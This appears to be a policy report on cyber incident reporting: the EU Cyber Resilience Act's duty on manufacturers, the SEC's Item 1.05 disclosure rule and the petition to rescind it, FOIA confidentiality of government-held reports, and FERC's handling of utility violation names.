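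The UK bill would require medium and large managed service providers to report incidents. It was still before the House of Lords when Jones discussed it in *Cyber resilience reporting* (2026), after the EU's new duty on manufacturers began in September.

### The EU's duty on manufacturers

NIS2 does not cover software makers as such, so the EU wrote a separate law for them, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to report certain events. The term covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, from phone apps to industrial sensors, including older products that the maker no longer sells or supports. Standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act unless a product needs them to perform one of its functions, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

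Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if, for example, it damages the product's ability to protect important data. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous flaw in its own tests doesn't have to report it unless somebody has exploited it.

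As under NIS2, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due after a fix is available, while the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* (2026), a maker must assess every signal immediately. It counts as aware, and the clock starts, once the assessment shows with a "sufficient degree of certainty" that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its product, even if the root cause is unknown. If a customer reports stolen data on Friday at 16:30 and the maker leaves the ticket open all weekend, a notification on Monday may already be late. But makers don't have to staff their support desks at weekends, so if the same message arrives on Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday morning,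 the early warning may not be due until Tuesday. This makes compliance easier for small firms, but attackers can also plan around weekends.

Each event needs only one report, even from a group with many subsidiaries. The maker files the report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and selects the response team of the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. That team and ENISA normally receive the report at the same time. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team then passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and shares some information with the authorities that enforce product rules.

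Many products contain the same third-party component, so a single flaw could lead to many duplicate reports. Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's guidance, a maker must report a flaw in a component only if somebody has exploited it in the maker's own product. Otherwise the maker must deal with the flaw and tell whoever maintains the component. If 400 makers use a library and attackers exploit it in the products of three, authorities receive three reports instead of 400, but they must then find out which other products are exposed.

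The maker must also tell affected users, and in some cases all users (Mondaq, *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*, 2026), but it can't warn customers it doesn't know about. Aurimas Bakas, who heads the vendor Copla, says he worries most about firmware a customer installed in 2021 and never touched again (Help Net Security, *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends*, 2026). He recommends a register of every version still in use and who runs it. Customers need a register too. Jones, whose employer Tanium sells device-tracking tools, argues that a warning is wasted if the customer needs days to find the affected machines.

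### The first months

Most of what is known so far about the new duty concerns the reporting platform. Only a week before the duty began, ENISA published the list of national teams that would receive reports, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026). The platform opened on time, but in English only and without a way for companies' own software to submit reports. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that staff have to type each notification into a form. If they choose the wrong country's team, that team may reject the notification, and they then have to file again.

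The platform's countdown for the 72-hour notification was also wrong in October, because it gave makers 48 hours from when they submitted the early warning. A maker that sent its warning four hours after becoming aware would therefore see its next report marked overdue 20 hours too early. ENISA planned to correct this, since the error was largest for the makers that reported fastest.

If the platform fails, ENISA tells makers to wait until it is back, although they may contact their national team directly in the meantime. Ireland has set up an emergency email address for reports, but it can be used only after ENISA has declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

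None of this shows whether the reports prevent attacks. The Act requires ENISA to produce its first report on trends by September 2028, 24 months after the reporting duty begins.

### A list of unpatched flaws

The early warning is due within 24 hours, but a fix may take weeks or months. Until then, government teams hold information about a flaw that attackers can still exploit on every customer's machine. If makers report 20 such flaws a month and take six weeks on average to fix each one, the platform will hold reports of about 30 unpatched flaws at any time. A criminal or foreign spy who broke into the platform could use them all, and a government's own intelligence service might also want to see them.

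The Act gives some protection against this. Under a delegated regulation from the European Commission (2026), the national team that first receives a notification may delay passing it on for justified security reasons. One condition concerns notifications that contain enough information for someone to create a way to exploit the flaw (text reproduced by Springlex, 2026). In particularly exceptional circumstances, the maker can also mark its 72-hour notification so that ENISA at first receives only part of it. The first national team still receives everything, so these rules reduce the number of copies but don't remove the risk.

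The risk is smaller than for a list of secret flaws, because attackers are already exploiting every flaw on this list. It will grow when the platform opens to voluntary reports, which may describe flaws that nobody has exploited. According to Fein and colleagues, participants in CISA's town halls had a similar concern that CIRCIA reports would gather details of companies' defences and unmitigated vulnerabilities in one place. CISA said it was willing to hear suggestions for narrowing the reports' content.

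The early warning would be safer without anything that helps an attacker reproduce the method. National teams need the product name, the affected versions and advice on limiting the damage, but they rarely need working attack code before a patch exists.

### MOVEit and the arithmetic of duplicates

In 2023, criminals exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from organisations around the world. Some victims had never used MOVEit but had given their data to a contractor that used it, such as a payroll firm.

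The Cyber Resilience Act did not apply then. Suppose a similar attack happened in the EU today. In this invented example, criminals steal personal data from 2,000 organisations that run the program. Of these, 1,900 lose their own data, and the other 100 are contractors that each lose the data of 30 clients. If the theft puts people at risk in every case, the 1,900 organisations and the contractors' 3,000 clients, 4,900 in total, must each notify a data protection authority. The program's maker files one notification under the Cyber Resilience Act.

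The maker's notification would probably arrive much sooner. If a customer alerts the maker on day 0, the early warning is due on day 1. A payroll firm might discover the theft on day 4 and need three days to work out whose files the criminals took. If each client then used its full 72 hours, the clients' notifications would arrive on day 10, when the criminals might already have finished.

Reading 4,900 notifications at an hour each would take one person almost three working years, and most would describe the same flaw. Many national authorities would share the work, and each might see only a small part of the attack. Anyone counting incidents would also have to decide whether to count the attack as one incident, 2,000 or 4,900.

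But the maker's notification would leave out most of the harm. The maker doesn't know which files its customers were transferring, and it may never have heard of the payroll firm's clients. It also has a commercial reason to describe the flaw as narrowly as possible. Customers' reports can reveal that the maker understated the flaw, and they show the authority whether the thief took staff phone numbers or bank details.

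Sometimes the supplier also has no flaw to report. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. Each customer could see only valid logins to its own account, while Snowflake could compare accounts. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not cover such a case, because no product flaw was involved and standalone cloud services are mostly out of scope. A reporting duty on cloud hosts should therefore cover patterns of misuse across customers' accounts as well as break-ins to the host's own systems.

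Reports from the supplier and from its customers are both useful, but they should not repeat each other. The supplier could describe the cause once and receive a reference number, which customers could quote when reporting the effects on them. A cloud host or managed service provider could attach a list of affected customers, which the agency could also use to find those that had failed to report. A software maker often couldn't provide a complete list, so its customers would still have to identify themselves.

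Existing laws can require several reports of the same incident. The Cyber Resilience Act's reports are due in addition to any under NIS2, DORA and data protection law, and Addleshaw Goddard describe the deadlines as only superficially similar. In the United States, CIRCIA provides an exemption from duplicate reports, but CISA named no existing requirement that would qualify in its proposal. The exemption also needs agreements between CISA and other agencies, and Federal News Network found in June 2026 that officials had given few details of progress on them.

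### What contracts add

A contract can require a supplier to tell its customer about a breach where the law doesn't. Fein and colleagues advise companies that expect to fall under CIRCIA to require prompt notice from their vendors, and Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) recommends checking that vendors would supply the necessary facts in time. A useful clause would set a deadline in hours, because "prompt" alone leaves room for the same delay as "without undue delay". It would also name a contact who answers at weekends, and require the supplier to preserve its logs and hand over indicators of compromise.

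A contract can also create a duty to report to the government. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors already report to the Pentagon under a standard clause in their contracts. The government can require this clause because it is a very large customer, whereas a dental practice buying cloud storage has to accept the provider's terms.

Contracts also bind only the parties to them. The payroll firm's clients have no contract with the maker of its file-transfer program, and many products include open-source code whose authors have no contract with anyone who uses it. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover part of that gap from 11 December 2027, when reporting duties begin for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support the development of such code. And if a supplier breaks a notice clause, the customer can claim damages but will not have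 been warned in time.

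## Should reports be published or go only to the government?

Under most of the regimes described so far, reports go to an authority, which decides what to pass on. The US rule for listed companies instead requires a public filing, which investors, customers and attackers can all read on the same day. If the law makes a supplier publish a breach, customers it didn't warn may still read about it in the news.

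### What each audience does with the news

Suppose a listed pharmacy chain discovers that someone has copied its customers' card numbers and prescription records. Once the theft is public, investors can estimate its cost and adjust the price they will pay for the shares. Until then, executives and advisers who know about it could sell to people who don't, which is illegal but hard to detect. Customers can cancel a card or watch for fraud, but they need to know whose data the thief took, and a report that mentions only "certain customer information" is too vague for that.

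A public filing can alert attackers who don't know that the company has noticed them. A spy who has been reading its email for a year, for example, might respond by erasing traces or switching to another stolen account. This is not a concern with a ransomware gang that left a note, because it already knows that the company has noticed. Other criminals can also learn from the filing that the company's defences have failed once and that its security staff are busy.

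An agency that receives the report confidentially can warn other pharmacies without naming the victim. But this doesn't help the victim's investors or customers, and nobody outside the agency can check whether it used the report.

### What a listed company must publish

The SEC's rule took effect on 18 December 2023. Within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, a listed company must report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular financial reports.

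The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the material impact it has had or is reasonably likely to have. Material impact can include harm to the company's reputation or customer relations, as well as financial loss. The company may omit technical details about its systems, weaknesses and planned response if they would hinder that response. It may also omit facts it does not yet have, but it must add them in an amendment within four business days of obtaining them, as Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) explains.

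The Attorney General can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety. According to Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), the delay can last from 30 to 120 days. There seems to be no public count of how often the Attorney General has granted a delay, so it is hard to say whether the exception is too narrow, as banks complain, or whether companies seldom need it.

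### What the filings contained

In the first months of the SEC's rule, companies often filed before they knew whether an incident was material. The clothing company V.F. Corporation filed three days before the rule took effect and wrote that it had not yet determined whether the attack was reasonably likely to have a material financial impact. SEC staff asked for more detail, and the company's January 2024 amendment disclosed no further material impacts.

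In guidance published on 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to disclose an incident under another heading, such as Item 8.01, if they had found it immaterial or had not yet decided whether it was material. Item 8.01 is for voluntary announcements and has no deadline. If a company later finds the incident material, it must still file under Item 1.05. A company that already knows an incident is material, but not how large the impact will be, should file under Item 1.05 and add the impact later.

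Debevoise, a law firm, counted the companies that filed before and after the guidance:

| | Before 21 May 2024 | After, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies whose first filing named a material impact | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

The guidance mostly moved disclosures from one heading to the other. Between four and five companies a month disclosed an incident before the guidance, and about as many did afterwards, allowing for three companies that used both headings. Investors now learn more from an Item 1.05 filing, because the company is much more likely to have found a material impact.

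The drawback is that a company can appear open by filing under Item 8.01 while putting off the decision on materiality. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that by May 2026 Debevoise had counted 29 companies filing under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, and that few of the voluntary filings led to a later finding of materiality. Most of those incidents may have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

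Companies filed quickly under Item 1.05. Half did so within 4.5 business days of detecting the incident, although the rule's four days start only once the company decides the incident is material. But the filings often left out what customers would most want to know. Of the 26 companies in Debevoise's first-year count, 20 reported that someone had accessed or taken data, but only six of these described the data in the first filing. Nine more did so in an amendment. About two thirds of the 26 reported disrupted operations, and in 14 cases the company's own efforts to contain the attack caused at least part of the disruption. Six described the suspected attacker, and one of them first blamed a foreign state and later a criminal group. None reported paying a ransom.

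A second count, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covers 80 filings that 54 companies made under Item 1.05 and the voluntary headings up to January 2025. Companies disclosed the theft of corporate data in 40% of the incidents (Morrison, 2025, *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*).

Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies gave only the bare minimum of detail. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that later filings described the affected systems and data more fully than the first ones. Both may be right, since the first filings gave little detail.

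### A gang complains to the regulator

After attacking MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC in November 2023 that the company had not disclosed the breach. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), which five banking and securities associations submitted, cites the case as evidence that criminals use the SEC's disclosure rule to pressure victims.

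The complaint had no legal force because the rule did not take effect until the following month. Even under the rule, the four days start only when the company decides the incident is material, and an attacker is unlikely to know when that happened. But a frightened executive may not work this out, and a complaint to a regulator attracts press attention.

Consumer Reports and three other advocacy groups reply that the threat gives the gang no leverage, whether or not the incident is material. A company need not disclose an immaterial incident and must disclose a material one anyway, so it has no reason to pay for the gang's silence. This is persuasive for a company that has decided whether the incident is material, but less so for one still investigating, which might pay to gain time. The threat also works on a company that intends to hide a material incident, so the rule does give the gang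 leverage there. However, a gang that has stolen data can already threaten to publish it, which is usually more frightening.

### The petition to rescind the rule

The associations submitted their petition on 22 May 2025. They asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies, and gave six reasons:

- Public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting, which exists to protect critical infrastructure and warn other potential victims.
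- The Attorney General's delay is complex and narrow, and interferes with incident response and police investigations.
- Companies and investors cannot easily tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones.
- Criminals use the rule for extortion.
- Early disclosure can worsen a company's position with its insurers and in lawsuits.
- Fear of disclosure discourages frank discussion inside companies and routine sharing with others.

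They add that companies would still have to disclose material information under older securities rules.

The first reason is the most serious, but it is weaker when the agency has time to act before publication. In the earlier example of one attack under five regimes, an agency that acted promptly would have had about six days between the CIRCIA report and the SEC filing to warn others quietly. The conflict remains if the company decides on the first day that the incident is material, or if the agency is slow. It also remains in espionage cases, where investigators may want to watch an intruder for months.

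The advocates reply in their letter that the SEC's guidance has largely cleared up the confusion, and Debevoise's counts support this. On police work, they point out that the public knew about the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare long before investigators had finished, and that the investigations went ahead. These cases show that publicity need not stop an investigation, but it may still harm one. The advocates worry most that a company allowed to wait until it has fully dealt with an incident could keep it from investors for years.

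The SEC's docket for the petition, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), listed only three comments by January 2026: the advocates' letter, one from a manufacturers' association and one from a bank.

The petition has a sympathetic audience at the SEC. Paul Atkins became its chair in April 2025, and the two Republican commissioners who opposed the rule in 2023 are now in a Republican majority, according to LexBlog. In January 2026 Atkins ordered a review of Regulation S-K, which governs much of what listed companies disclose, because he thought it buried investors in an "avalanche" of information (Debevoise (2026)). In a letter of 10 April, the five associations repeated their request and, as a fallback, asked the SEC to narrow the rule and protect companies' forward-looking statements about cyber risk, according to freewritings.law. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming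 Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same changes for foreign companies.

The community bankers' association, which signed the letter, says attackers can use published operational details as a roadmap (ICBA, 2026). This objection applies more strongly to the SEC's separate requirement that companies describe their cyber defences every year than to Item 1.05, which lets companies omit sensitive technical details.

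On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect (Cooley, *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). It does not appear to have made a similar proposal for Item 1.05 by early December. In July, SEC Chair Atkins said that the agency should return to requiring material information (*Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*). This is not obviously an argument against Item 1.05, which covers only material incidents.

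### Does publication improve security?

Share prices react to the filings. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) compared share prices the day before and five trading days after 54 Item 1.05 filings by 36 companies. Prices fell 3.07% on average. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%.

These figures are rough. Block did not subtract movements in the wider market, so a bad week for all shares would look like an effect of the filings. He treated each filing as a separate incident, but 15 companies filed more than once, and some of those filings were probably updates on the same attack. He sorted companies by their current market value instead of their value before the attack. A company whose shares fell sharply after its filing was therefore more likely to count as small, which exaggerates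 the difference between small and large companies.

Most earlier studies of share prices also find an initial fall after a breach becomes known, though some researchers consider it temporary, according to the literature review in *A framework for effective corporate communication after cyber security incidents* (2020). The fall shows that investors learned something, but not how much of the loss came from the attack and how much from making it public. It also does not show that companies improve their defences to avoid such losses.

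Publication might improve security if companies feared losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) looked for such losses after the 2014 breach at the hardware retailer Home Depot, in which thieves stole 56 million card numbers. It compared 188 stores within three miles of a branch of Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 stores farther away, because customers could switch most easily where a Lowe's was close. Over 20 weeks around the disclosure, it found no sign that sales fell more at the stores near a Lowe's.

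The study is less conclusive than its title. The estimated effect on sales is zero, but the margin of error allows a relative fall of around 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design would also miss any loss of customers that was equal across all Home Depot stores. The study covers only one retailer, where people buy things like paint and timber. A bank or a password manager might lose more customers, because customers pay it to keep something safe.

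The better evidence concerns notices to people whose data was stolen. US states passed their breach notification laws in different years, from California in 2002 to Alabama and South Dakota in 2018, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) reports that a 2011 study by Romanosky and colleagues found that the laws reduced identity theft. The fall in consumer complaints after some states closed the encryption loophole, mentioned earlier, also suggests that these laws affect outcomes for consumers. Neither result shows whether companies improved their security or customers protected themselves. They also provide little evidence about filings for investors, which often don't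 tell customers whether their data was stolen.

The main argument for Item 1.05 is therefore fairness to investors. That is a good reason for a securities regulator to require publication, but a weak one for making every hospital and water utility publish incident reports.

### Designs between secrecy and publication

**Delayed publication** gives an agency time to warn others first, but people who buy the company's shares in the meantime pay too much. If news of a breach would lower the share price by 3% and investors trade $10 million of the shares a day, buyers overpay by about $300,000 a day. Over a 30-day delay, with about 21 trading days, they overpay by $6.3 million. The sellers gain the same amount, so the delay transfers money between investors rather than destroying it. But the buyers don't deserve the loss, and every lawyer and consultant the company hires adds to the number of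 people who could trade on the secret.

A delay in publication also needs a fixed end. If it lasts until the company has dealt with the incident, the company controls the date. A law could require publication when a fix is available or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and let an outside official extend the period for a stated reason.

Anonymised summaries keep much of what other defenders need, such as the method of attack and the defence that failed. NERC already publishes one each year for the electricity grid. In *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2023), Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues ask European data protection authorities to publish more of what they learn from breach reports, because it would help people analyse security threats. But investors and customers get nothing from a summary without names, and readers may still guess the name in a sector with five large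 companies.

**Notice to affected people only** is the approach of the EU's data protection law, which sorts breaches by risk. A company that loses a well-encrypted laptop need only record the loss if it still has the key and a copy of the data. If a breach poses some risk to people, the company must tell the authority. If the risk is high, it must also tell those people in plain language and suggest what they can do, such as changing a password. If the company has not told them, the authority can order it to.

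Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues expect these notices to push companies towards better security, but they warn against expecting much from the recipients. People can replace a card number but not a medical history, and few will switch to another provider. Notices can also come late. In US data the researchers cite, companies on average took the full time the law allowed to tell people.

A notice to 100,000 customers will probably reach a journalist within hours, so requiring companies to notify affected customers amounts to publication for large breaches. Incidents stay confidential mainly when few people are at risk or the attacker took no personal data. An agency could use this distinction by receiving every report first, requiring the company to notify people as soon as they can protect themselves, and leaving disclosure to investors to securities law. It could then keep an attack on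 a water utility's pumps confidential while warning other utilities, but a pharmacy's customers would learn within days that their card numbers had been stolen.

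## Can governments keep the reports they receive confidential?

A U.S. federal agency that chooses not to publish a company's incident report may still have to release it. Anyone, including a journalist or a rival company, can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must then release them unless one of nine exemptions or three exclusions applies, as FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019) explains.

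### How a request works

A dispute over the names of electric utilities shows how a request for disclosure can proceed. On 18 December 2018 Michael Mabee, a writer on grid security who had processed such requests for the federal government for two decades, asked FERC to name utilities that had broken security standards. FERC invited objections in January 2019, and NERC and the Trade Associations (2019) sent theirs ten days later. At the end of February FERC gave notice that it intended to release some names, and on 18 March it released the first two. It refused to release others in April and rejected Mabee's appeal in June. He sued in November, according to the log in *COVERUP UPDATE* (Mabee, 2022).

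The people who supplied the information can object before an agency releases it, but the agency makes the decision, which a court can overrule. The outcome depends on which exemption the agency can use.

### Three layers of protection

Exemption 4, for confidential commercial or financial information, fits most business information. The Supreme Court defined "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case in which the newspaper Argus Leader sought food stamp figures for individual shops. The government had long promised retailers to keep such figures private, to persuade them to join the scheme (Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019)). The Court ruled against the newspaper by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019)).

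The Court held that information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019)). The test depends on how the company handles the information, not on how much harm publication would do. A hospital has a good claim if it restricts access to its incident reports and sends one to an agency that has promised secrecy, but its claim is weaker for facts it has already put in a press release. The words "at least" leave open whether information is confidential if the agency promised nothing. Some of a report, such as the number of patients the hospital turned away, may not be commercial information.

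Congress had created a more specific protection in 2002, for what officials call protected critical infrastructure information. It covers the information a company voluntarily submits to a federal agency for purposes such as analysis, warning or recovery, as well as the company's identity (U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information*). The company must attach an express statement that the submission is voluntary. State and local governments may not pass the information on without the company's written consent, and may use it only to protect infrastructure or to pursue a crime, according to the U.S. Code.

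The word "voluntarily" is a problem for a mandatory regime, because a company that reports under threat of subpoena isn't volunteering. So Congress wrote a separate exemption into CIRCIA, which covers both required and voluntary reports. Under the U.S. Code, these reports:

- count as the company's commercial, financial and proprietary information if the company designates them as such;
- are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from state, tribal and local laws on open records and open meetings;
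- do not waive any legal privilege or trade secret protection.

The federal exemption in the second item relies on Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects. CISA would only have to show that the document is a CIRCIA report, not how the company normally treats such information. Only the first item requires designation, so a company that forgot to mark its report would probably still have the exemption.

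Without the wording on state laws, a resident could use a state's records law to request a report on a water utility that CISA had shared with the state's emergency office. A state that collects its own reports still has to write its own exemption, as California did for reports from frontier developers.

CIRCIA's clause on privilege matters because companies often investigate incidents through their lawyers. If a company shows the government a privileged document, opponents in a lawsuit may argue that it has given up the privilege and must show them the document too. Under the clause, sending the report doesn't give up the privilege. But the clause doesn't make ordinary facts privileged, and it doesn't settle how far a court or regulator may use the report itself.

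### Who can still see an exempt report

A disclosure exemption limits what the public can demand, but it doesn't stop officials from sharing a report with other agencies, as CIRCIA requires CISA to do. If six agencies each let ten people open a report, 60 people can read it, and carelessness at any one agency can expose it.

Reports can also become public through the legislature. An agency can't use freedom of information exemptions to refuse a request from a congressional committee, and the committee can publish what it learns. This may be desirable, since Congress has to judge whether the law works, but a company can't assume that only technical staff will read its report.

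Reports can also leak without any legal process. FERC's staff warned that a utility's name could get out through "inadvertent or intentional disclosure by employees or contractors". A criminal penalty might deter intentional leaks, but it wouldn't prevent accidents such as an email sent to the wrong address. An exemption from disclosure also doesn't protect reports from theft.

### The break-in at CISA

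In January 2024 an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a CISA system that chemical facilities used to send the agency information about their security. The intruder exploited a flaw in a remote-access device made by Ivanti and installed a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on a machine remotely. According to the notice quoted by Security Affairs, the intruder used the shell several times over two days. CISA found no sign that the intruder got beyond the device or took data.

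Even so, CISA (2024) told the facilities that the intruder might have had access to their screening surveys, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, staff vetting submissions and user accounts. An attacker with both a vulnerability assessment and a security plan would know where a chemical plant is weak and how its guards are supposed to respond. A freedom of information exemption could have kept journalists from obtaining these documents, but it would not have stopped this intruder.

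CISA's letter is dated 20 June, almost five months after the agency spotted the intrusion on 26 January. Recorded Future News had reported the incident in March, when CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline (The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*), but the June letter was the agency's first official disclosure (TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*). It advised account holders to change any password they had used elsewhere, but the delay made this advice less useful.

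The comparison with CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline is slightly unfair, because a company's first report goes to an agency, while this letter went to the people whose information was at risk. But a chemical company whose security plan may have been exposed needs a warning as quickly as any other victim.

The case was a near miss by CISA's account, and the files were security plans rather than incident reports. But CIRCIA reports would hold similar material, because the statute requires them to describe the victim's defences. Besides improving its security, an agency could store companies' names apart from the technical details and delete descriptions of weaknesses once the companies have fixed them. An intruder who reached one database would then find either companies' names or their weaknesses, but not which company had which weakness. These measures would, however, make it harder for analysts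 to revisit an old case when a new one resembles it.

### The fight over naming utilities

Mabee and FERC's dispute was about penalties rather than incidents. NERC can penalise utilities that break its cybersecurity standards, subject to FERC's review. From July 2010, NERC's public notices described the violation and the repair but called the utility an "unidentified registered entity". FERC's staff found one exception in nine years, a federal power marketer whose identity mattered because it disputed FERC's power to fine a federal body.

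Nobody asked FERC to name a utility penalized for cybersecurity violations until 2018, when Mabee requested the name of the one that received a $2.7 million penalty. After an appeal, he learned that it was Pacific Gas and Electric. Requests multiplied after this case and another with a $10 million penalty, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Staff Proposes Risky Plan to Identify Utilities with Cybersecurity Violations* (2019).

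The three requests in Mabee's lawsuit covered 253 case files and about 1,500 entities. According to FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), its staff assessed them individually, considering, among other things, whether the violation was administrative or technical, whether the utility had fixed it and since passed an audit, how much time had passed, and whether the name would help an attacker who had also read the public notice. A court ordered FERC to process at least ten files a month, and FERC finished in January 2022. It had released 141 names (just over 9%) and withheld 1,349. Many of the released cases had carried no fine.

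*Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025) compares two cases that NERC filed on the same day in 2010. Both concerned the same standard on staff training and access, and NERC had certified both as fixed. In 2019 FERC named the utility in one case, Duke Energy. In 2021 it refused to name the utility in the other, where the fixes were mainly staff training and better records of training and background checks. It is hard to see from those fixes why naming the second utility would be more dangerous than naming the first.

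The inconsistency also matters legally. Mabee argues that Exemption 3 applies only where a statute leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria, and that FERC was plainly using discretion. FERC replies that the names it withheld are "critical electric infrastructure information", which a 2015 law exempts from disclosure. Officials have to decide what falls into that category, so each name became a dispute. CIRCIA's exemption would avoid most such disputes because it covers the whole report. Mabee and FERC were still filing papers in January 2025.

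Under FERC's rules, a designation lasts up to five years unless officials renew it. However, the information stays non-public after the designation lapses, until an official lifts that restriction. An expiry date of this kind does little to make information public unless release is automatic.

In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to reverse the system by publishing the utility's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty, while keeping the details secret. They thought named utilities might face more scanning and phishing, but that attackers would learn nothing about the weakness from the name alone. Utilities objected that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors", as Utility Dive reported, while consumer advocates and state representatives asked for more openness (S&P Global (2020)).

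On 23 September 2020 the staffs decided to publish neither the names nor the details. NERC would ask FERC to treat all of each filing as confidential, and would stop posting redacted versions. Morgan Lewis had pointed out that the old anonymous notices showed other utilities how regulators interpreted the standards, which mistakes were common and which repairs worked. FERC's staff still publish some general lessons. In their October 2025 report, which draws on non-public audits (Troutman Energy Report (2025)), they warn, for example, that some utilities used cloud services without checking that these met the standards (JD Supra's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*).

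### Does secrecy buy better reports?

Companies argue that they will write only what the law requires if outsiders may read their reports. The notices that US companies send to breach victims support this argument, since most no longer gave a cause by 2025. Confidentiality may be necessary for candour but isn't enough, since electric utilities file very few incident reports even though NERC publishes them only as anonymised summaries.

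The security argument for withholding violators' names depends on how much the names add to what an attacker can already find out. Mabee notes that NERC already publishes a register of all 1,744 organisations in the system with their functions, which he thinks would help a terrorist more than a list of old violations. This is only partly convincing, because the register doesn't show which organisations have been careless. A violator's name is useful to both the public and an attacker because it suggests that the company manages its security badly. The name becomes less useful to an attacker as the violation ages, and one that a utility repaired twelve years ago would be of very little use. A state regulator could still learn a good deal from seeing that a utility had five violations over twelve years, even if it had repaired them all.

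Customers also have a direct interest. Mabee says that in several cases utilities asked to recover their penalties through electricity bills, so customers could be paying for violations nobody had told them about. He also expects naming violators to make other utilities more diligent (Mabee (2018), in *FOIA Request*). This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it happened after FERC named the first 141.

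Secrecy also protects agencies from scrutiny. Journalists, not CISA, first told the public about the break-in at the chemical security system. Under CIRCIA's exemption, nobody outside government could obtain the reports needed to check whether CISA had delayed a warning for two months. CISA could publish the typical time between a first report and the warning that followed without exposing any company.

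The case for naming companies is much stronger for penalties than for incident reports. A penalty follows a regulator's finding, usually after the repair, while an incident report is a company's own early account of an attack that may still be going on. A reasonable rule would keep incident reports exempt from disclosure and automatically publish the names in penalty cases a fixed time after the repair.

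### When a statistic identifies a company

Governments usually compromise by publishing totals. For example, an agency might publish a year's totals for one state but withhold the electricity figures because that sector is small.

| Sector | Companies in the state | Reports | Hours of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 60 | 9 | 310 |
| Water | 45 | 4 | 95 |
| Electricity | 2 | Withheld | Withheld |
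| All | 107 | 14 | 477 |

Anyone can recover the missing figures by subtraction. The electricity sector made one report (14 − 9 − 4), about an outage that lasted 72 hours (477 − 310 − 95). Someone with no other information has an even chance of guessing which of the two companies made it. The company that did not report knows it was the other one, and so does any customer who remembers three days without online billing.

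The agency can fix this by merging water and electricity into one row, with 5 reports from 47 companies and 167 hours of outage. The electricity company can then no longer tell whether its rival reported. But readers lose the separate figure for water, even though nobody could be identified from it.

Requiring every published figure to cover at least, say, three reports would not be enough to keep companies anonymous. If a state has five ports and the table shows five ports reporting, readers know that every port had an incident. The risk of identification depends on how many companies could fit the published facts. A summary that mentions a water utility leaves 45 candidates. If it adds that the utility serves more than a million people, perhaps three remain, and if it names the billing supplier, there may be only one. FERC's staff similarly worried that readers of NERC's anonymous notices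 might identify a utility "through deduction" from details that seemed insignificant.

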